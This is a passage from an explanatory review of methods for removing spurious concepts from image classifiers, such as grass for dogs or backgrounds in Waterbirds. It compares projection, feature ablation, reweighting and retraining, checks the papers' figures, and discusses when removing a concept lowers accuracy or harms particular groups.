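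Unusual behaviour isn't a reliable sign of a shortcut either. Pahde and colleagues warn that it may be valid clinical reasoning that the network rarely needs. They also found that a shortcut may not look unusual. In a set of heart recordings, they planted static noise in half of the training examples of one class. When they grouped the recordings by how the network had classified them, the noisy ones formed a cluster but weren't outliers.

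If the network does not use a concept, removing it has no benefit, however strong the association. If it does, the benefit depends on how often the concept causes errors in use. Suppose cats on grass make up 10 percent of the photographs a classifier will process, and grass causes it to misclassify 30 percent of them. Removing the shortcut could correct at most 3 percent of all photographs. If it corrected all of these but lowered accuracy on the other photographs by one point, the net gain would be 2.1 points. If cats on grass made up only 2 percent of photographs, removal would instead lower overall accuracy by about 0.4 points. A similar loss might still be acceptable in a medical classifier if the corrected errors were missed cancers in one group of patients.

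### How ESCAPE removes a concept

ESCAPE removes a concept by *projection*, a technique that other researchers had used to take gender out of word vectors. If **v**ᵢ is an image's activations and **v**_c is the concept vector, the edited activations are

**v**ᵢ − [(**v**ᵢ · **v**_c) ÷ (**v**_c · **v**_c)] **v**_c

The fraction measures how much of the concept vector the image's activations contain, and the formula subtracts that amount. In the earlier invented layer, with one activation for dog ears and one for grass, a photograph might have the activations (3, 4). If the grass vector is (0, 2), the fraction is 8 ÷ 4 = 2, so the edited activations are (3, 4) − 2 × (0, 2) = (3, 0), which removes the grass and leaves the ears unchanged. If the grass vector also included some activation for ears, subtracting it would remove evidence for the dog too, as in the earlier ablation example.

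Ahn and colleagues apply this edit only to the training images that score highest for the concept. Editing those images can't by itself change how the network classifies a new photograph, so the later layers presumably have to be retrained on the edited activations. The edit also removes grass from any high-scoring cat pictures, even though those pictures could help the network learn not to associate grass with dogs.

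### The curve of remaining bias

To help users decide how many images to edit, ESCAPE draws a curve of the association that remains. The printed formula is

remaining bias = 1 − (disparity after − disparity before) ÷ disparity before

This can't be what the chart shows. If editing reduces the between-class disparity from 100 to 60, the formula gives 1.4, and if editing removes the disparity completely, it gives 2. The paper's description of the chart has the value starting at 1.0 and falling as the user edits more images, which fits a simpler ratio:

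remaining bias = disparity after ÷ disparity before

In the example, this gives 0.6.

Users set a slider to weigh the number of edited images against the remaining bias, and the system highlights a recommended point. One of the two experts could edit up to 413 images for grass and chose 200, because the curve began to flatten there. In the user study, 8 of the 11 people who used ESCAPE also chose the point where the curve bends. (The paper reports this share as 45 percent, but 8 of 11 is 73 percent.) Two others chose the point that removed the most bias, and one edited as many images as possible.

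The bend in the curve is a reasonable place to stop if the aim is to reduce the association, but accuracy may be highest elsewhere. Projection sets the similarity between an edited image and the concept vector to zero, so if most of the edited images are dogs, the curve will tend to fall even for a concept the network doesn't use. Three participants found this part of ESCAPE less useful than the rest or weren't sure that any correction was necessary. Their doubt was reasonable, because the curve doesn't measure how much the network relies on the concept or how much accuracy is lost by removing it.

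Pahde and colleagues found that measures of a network's internals can fail to match its behaviour after a correction. On skin lesions, projection achieved the best TCAV and heatmap results of any method for one of their networks, but the network still did poorly on images with the artefact. On heart recordings, two corrections improved accuracy while barely changing the TCAV score.

Ahn and colleagues measured accuracy before and after editing. They took the concepts for the skewed cats and dogs from participants' choices and chose the others themselves using the curve.

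| Data | Concept and class | Images edited | Association removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After editing random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs, skewed | Grass, dog | 200 | 50.7% | 0.918 | 0.932 | 0.915 |
| Cats and dogs, skewed | Person, dog | 100 | 13% | 0.918 | 0.922 | 0.915 |
| Cats and dogs, original | Grass, dog | 400 | 10.9% | 0.880 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| Cats and dogs, original | Cage, cat | 200 | 12.9% | 0.880 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
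| Celebrity portraits | Smiling, female | 300 | 19.7% | 0.906 | 0.910 | 0.900 |
| Celebrity portraits | Eyeglasses, male | 600 | 41.7% | 0.906 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| Trains and aeroplanes | Straight lines, aeroplane | 50 | 49.6% | 0.813 | 0.820 | 0.811 |

Accuracy rose in every row, but by less than one point except for grass in the skewed data, where it rose by 1.4 points. In a test set of 500 photographs, that would mean only seven more classified correctly. Removing more of an association also did not reliably produce a larger gain. Removing 41.7 percent of the association for eyeglasses raised accuracy by 0.5 points, while removing 12.9 percent for cages raised it by 0.7.

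The comparison with random images suggests that the user's choice of images to edit matters. It doesn't show that the choice of concept matters. Testing that would require removing a random direction from the same images. Accuracy on pictures of cats on grass would also have been more informative than overall accuracy, since those are the pictures the correction is supposed to help.

### Ablating features in a trained network

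Other methods change the network's activations during prediction instead of changing the training data. Chen, Li and Peng, whose circuit plot appeared earlier, tested this on Waterbirds using a linear classifier on top of CLIP. They identified the features that contributed to predictions on training images with water backgrounds, and those that contributed on images with land backgrounds. They assumed that features identified in both sets of images represented birds and that features identified in only one represented the background. They then replaced each background feature's activation with its average.

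| Features ablated | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Random active features | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Chosen with a sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Chosen by hand with SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Chosen with concept circuits | 0.95 | 0.71 |

SpLiCE describes CLIP's final activations using named concepts, so a person can remove ones such as "bamboo" and "forest". The circuit method did better on the worst group without anyone picking features. But it requires labels for which training images show water and which show land, so it can only remove a shortcut that is already known.

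Both columns cover birds on land, which makes the gain hard to interpret. If ablation only made the classifier more likely to answer "waterbird", accuracy would rise for waterbirds and fall for landbirds, as it did here. Ablating random features had the opposite effect, so ablation can evidently shift the balance between the two answers. If the classifier's scores for the two groups follow normal curves of equal width, moving its threshold until landbird accuracy fell to 0.95 would raise waterbird accuracy to about 0.64 without any ablation. The circuit method reached 0.71, so some of the improvement is probably real. Results for landbirds on water would help separate the two explanations, because accuracy there should rise if the classifier ignores the background but would fall if its threshold has shifted.

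*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a smaller intervention, the ablation of one feature per class. Its researchers represented each layer with sparse autoencoder features and estimated how much an earlier feature *u* affects the class score *m* through a later feature *d*:

influence = (change in *m* per unit of *d*) × (change in *d* per unit of *u*) × (*u* − median *u*)

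If *u* is 2 above its median, each unit of *u* raises *d* by 0.5, and each unit of *d* raises the class score by 0.3, then the influence of *u* on the class score through *d* is 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3. Starting from the last layer, the method keeps the few most influential features, then looks for features in the previous layer that influence them. For a freight car, the researchers traced the main feature back to features for graffiti, containers and wheels.

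They did this for seven ImageNet classes with shortcuts that Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported, using one image per class. After they ablated the spurious features, the chance that a real photograph of the class outscored a photograph of the cue alone rose from 0.854 to 0.904. SpuFix, a correction by Neuhaus and colleagues that uses all the training images of a class, reached 0.917. Achieving most of SpuFix's improvement with one image per class is impressive, but the researchers knew which shortcut to look for and picked images that contained it.

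Overall ImageNet accuracy fell only from 0.849 to 0.848, but this could hide a larger drop in the seven classes, which account for just 350 of the 50,000 validation images. The overall drop of 0.1 percentage points is about 50 images. If all 50 were in those classes, accuracy there would have fallen by about 14 percentage points.

Removing a direction that contains more than the shortcut can do much more damage. Pahde and colleagues planted artefacts in three medical datasets, trained ResNet50 networks on them and then applied projection to every image at prediction time. They also tried a *reactive* version that edits only the images that seem to contain the artefact. The "with artefact" columns give accuracy after they inserted the artefact into images of every class.

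| Data and planted artefact | Clean images, before | With artefact, before | Clean images, projection on all | Clean images, reactive | With artefact, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, microscope circle | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Digestive tract, timestamp | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Chest X-rays, extra brightness | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Projecting every image lowered performance on clean images by 5 to 14 points, a loss Pahde and colleagues call "collateral damage". The reactive version avoided this loss, but on skin lesions it still left a 27-point gap between clean images and images with the artefact. Editing can stop a network from using a shortcut, but it can't train the network to use other features.

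### Retraining after removal

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* shows what happens when removal leaves no adequate concepts. A *concept bottleneck model* first scores an image for a set of recognisable concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone, so deleting a concept is easy. Six users marked the concepts they considered spurious in two such models, PIP-Net (whose concepts are image patches) and Post-hoc CBM (whose concepts are words).

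The paper's retraining method, CBDebug, turns the users' choices into weights for the training images. It makes a second copy of the data with the class labels shuffled, which breaks any link between the class and the marked concepts. It then trains a classifier to estimate the probability *p* that an example came from the shuffled copy:

weight = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

Rare combinations get large weights. With the Waterbirds group sizes and perfect background labels, each of the 56 waterbirds on land would get a weight of about 15, and each waterbird on water a weight of about 0.27. CBDebug also adds pictures of the marked concepts to images with low weights, for example by blending bamboo into a picture of a waterbird on water.

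The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. MetaShift is a collection of photographs in which classes are linked to their surroundings.

| Treatment | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| Removal only | 74.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| Removal, then ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 84.4 |
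| Reweighting only | 74.2 | 56.1 | 55.6 | 87.3 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 89.3 |

Removal alone helped PIP-Net slightly and made Post-hoc CBM much worse. The researchers suggest this is because PIP-Net has 100 to 200 concepts, whereas Post-hoc CBM has only 10 to 30 and may have neglected relevant ones in favour of the shortcut.

Ordinary retraining often replaced one background concept with another. After users removed "beach", "harbor" and "lake", the retrained model used "water" for waterbirds, and it used "bamboo" instead of "forest" and "tree" for landbirds. With CBDebug, the top concepts were all parts or colours of birds. But most of the benefit for Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds came from the weights, and the results there varied widely between sessions (standard deviation of 16.2 points).

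A language model could also mark which concepts to act on. With the language model's choices, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 8.7 to 51.3 percent, while average accuracy fell from 76.2 to 68.7 percent.

A person can also choose images instead of concepts. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) argue that a shortcut may not be visible in the images with the highest scores for a class. They trained a network on images of simple shapes in which many of the squares were on the left. The squares with the highest scores were all large but not consistently on the left. The shortcut became visible only among images with scores near zero, which included other shapes on the left and squares elsewhere.

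The MID method collects these uncertain images, drops any with doubtful labels, and groups the rest by their activations. A person then looks at each group and decides what its images have in common. On CelebA, one group showed people with hair between brown and blond, another had images with poor lighting or other oddities, and the third showed blond people with masculine features. MID then retrains the last layer on a balanced selection from these groups.

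Worst-group accuracy rose from 68.4 to 87.8 percent on Waterbirds, while average accuracy fell only from 98.1 to 97.3 percent. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8 to 85.5 percent, but average accuracy fell from 95.4 to 90.9 percent. Some of the CelebA gain may have come from balancing the classes, which helped considerably on its own in the Clarify study.

The CelebA figures also show how much a correction can reduce overall accuracy. Blond men make up 180 of the 19,962 test portraits, so the improvement means that the classifier labels about 68 more of them correctly. The 4.5-point fall in average accuracy means about 900 more mistakes overall. Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on what the classifier is for, and can't be determined from a measure of association.

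### Who chose the concepts?

| Method | Who chose what to change | Evidence used |
|---|---|---|
| ESCAPE | Study participants or the researchers | Association plot, example images and the curve of remaining bias |
| Concept circuits | An automatic rule | Features active for only one of two labelled backgrounds |
| Residual replacement model | The researchers | The circuit for one image per class, with the shortcut already known |
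| CBDebug | Six users or a language model | Image patches or the names of concepts |
| MID | The researchers | Groups of images with scores near zero |
| Medical corrections | The researchers, who had planted the artefacts | Known artefact labels |

Almost all of these tests used a shortcut that was already known, so they measure how well a correction works once someone has chosen the right concept. Pahde and colleagues also found natural shortcuts, including rulers and plasters near skin lesions and pacemakers in chest X-rays, but measured the accuracy of their corrections on planted artefacts.

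CBDebug's users came closest to making a real choice, although they were instructed to look for spurious concepts. None of the methods in the table required the person choosing concepts to first estimate the downsides of removing them.

### Can removing a spurious concept do harm?

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that removal can lower accuracy even when the relevant features fully determine the answer and remain intact. Suppose the correct answer depends on two relevant features, and a spurious feature *s* is a different combination of the same two:

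*y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂  *s* = *z*₁ + α*z*₂

There is one training example, with *z*₁ = 1, *z*₂ = 0, *s* = 1 and *y* = 2. Many sets of weights fit it, and the training method picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. Without *s*, the model puts a weight of 2 on *z*₁. With *s*, it can put a weight of 1 on each, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². Its prediction is then

*z*₁ + *s* = 2*z*₁ + α*z*₂

The training example contains no information about *z*₂, so the model without *s* gives it a weight of 0. The model with *s* gives it a weight of α, and the correct weight is 2. Removing *s* increases the error whenever α is between 0 and 4, because α is then closer than 0 to the correct weight. For example, removal does harm if α is 1.5 but helps if α is −3.

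With more features, the guess can be right for some and wrong for others, so removal helps some groups and hurts others. Khani and Liang also prove that balancing the data doesn't avoid the problem. Even if *s* and *y* are independent in both the training and test data, removing *s* can raise or lower the error, depending on the other features.

A model with several spurious features can also shift its reliance from one to another. If *z*₁ and two spurious features all equal 1 in the only training example and *y* is 2, each gets a weight of ⅔. Removing one spurious feature raises the weight on the other to 1. The retrained bottleneck models behaved similarly when they replaced "beach" with "water".

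Khani and Liang found similar effects in real data. They trained small networks on 1,000 portraits from CelebA to recognise lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature:

| Group | Share of people | Accuracy with earrings feature (%) | Accuracy without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3 | 59.1 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6 | 85.2 |
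| Both | 15.8% | 95.0 | 84.1 |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5 | 82.5 |

Average accuracy fell by one point, and the two groups that lost accuracy contain about two-thirds of the people. But the worst group gained almost 26 points. Someone who cares about worst-group accuracy would call this a success, so the objection mainly counts against the idea that removal has no downsides.

Removing a concept can also harm a group that people want to protect. In a dataset of online comments, removing identity terms raised accuracy by 19 points on non-toxic comments containing the word "gay" but lowered it by 40 points on toxic ones, so the classifier may miss more abuse aimed at gay people.

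More data is one answer to the objection. In an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, Khani and Liang found that the gap between models with and without the spurious feature shrank as the training set grew. This makes sense because more examples leave less of the model undetermined. Their lipstick networks were trained on few labelled examples, so the losses from removal might be smaller for a large network with good pretrained features.

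They also propose a remedy, *robust self-training*, which uses unlabelled examples. The original model, which still has the spurious feature, labels these examples, and a second model learns from those labels and the real ones without seeing the feature. In the lipstick task, this raised average accuracy from 82.5 to 83.2 percent and kept accuracy for people with only earrings at 58.7 percent. Robust self-training worked less well on the toxic comments, partly because some comments are toxic about one group but not another, so the identity term can be relevant to the correct answer.

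The theory treats the spurious feature as a separate input that someone can delete, which is easier with a column of labels than with grass in a photograph. But O'Mahony and colleagues found a related effect without a separate input. They trained a network on shapes whose position was weakly linked to their class, and it did better on a test set without that link than a network trained on unbiased data. Performance fell only when the link became strong. They suggest the extra signal may have helped training, but they didn't establish why. A weak association is therefore not always worth removing.

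### Collecting data, reweighting, retraining or editing

Of these options, only collecting data can supply examples missing from the training set. If the training set has no black cats, for example, reweighting cannot add them. But the new images have to break the association. Balancing the waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set would take 1,001 more images of them on land, and another thousand ordinary photographs of waterbirds would mostly show water. Ahn and colleagues suggest using their concept scores to find suitable images in larger collections.

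Reweighting needs no new images, but it relies heavily on the few existing images that break the association. The 1,113 waterbirds would provide about as much statistical information under the ideal weights calculated above as 101 equally weighted ones. A large network could memorise the 56 waterbirds on land instead of learning what waterbirds look like. CBDebug adds altered images partly for this reason.

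Retraining can teach a network new behaviour as well as block the old. Retraining only the last layer takes little compute, but it can use only what the earlier layers have already learned. Retraining the whole network is slower and requires the full training data, which Pahde and colleagues consider impractical for repeated corrections. For their ResNet50 networks, it worked best to continue training while penalising changes in the prediction along the artefact's concept vector. Accuracy on images with the artefact then came close to accuracy on clean images.

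A network retrained on the same skewed data may learn the shortcut again, or a similar one. The text classifier that predicted professions did not, probably because little usable information about gender remained after ablation. A bird's background is harder to remove completely, since it can be water, a beach, a harbour or bamboo.

Editing activations is the quickest option and the easiest to undo, so it is a useful test before a repair that takes more work. If ablating the grass feature corrects the predictions for most pictures of cats on grass and doesn't change those for other pictures, the network probably relied on grass but also learned better features it can use instead. If accuracy collapses, the feature may have included part of the dog, in which case the practitioner needs a better concept vector. Alternatively, the network may have learned little except the shortcut, in which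 case training on better data would help.
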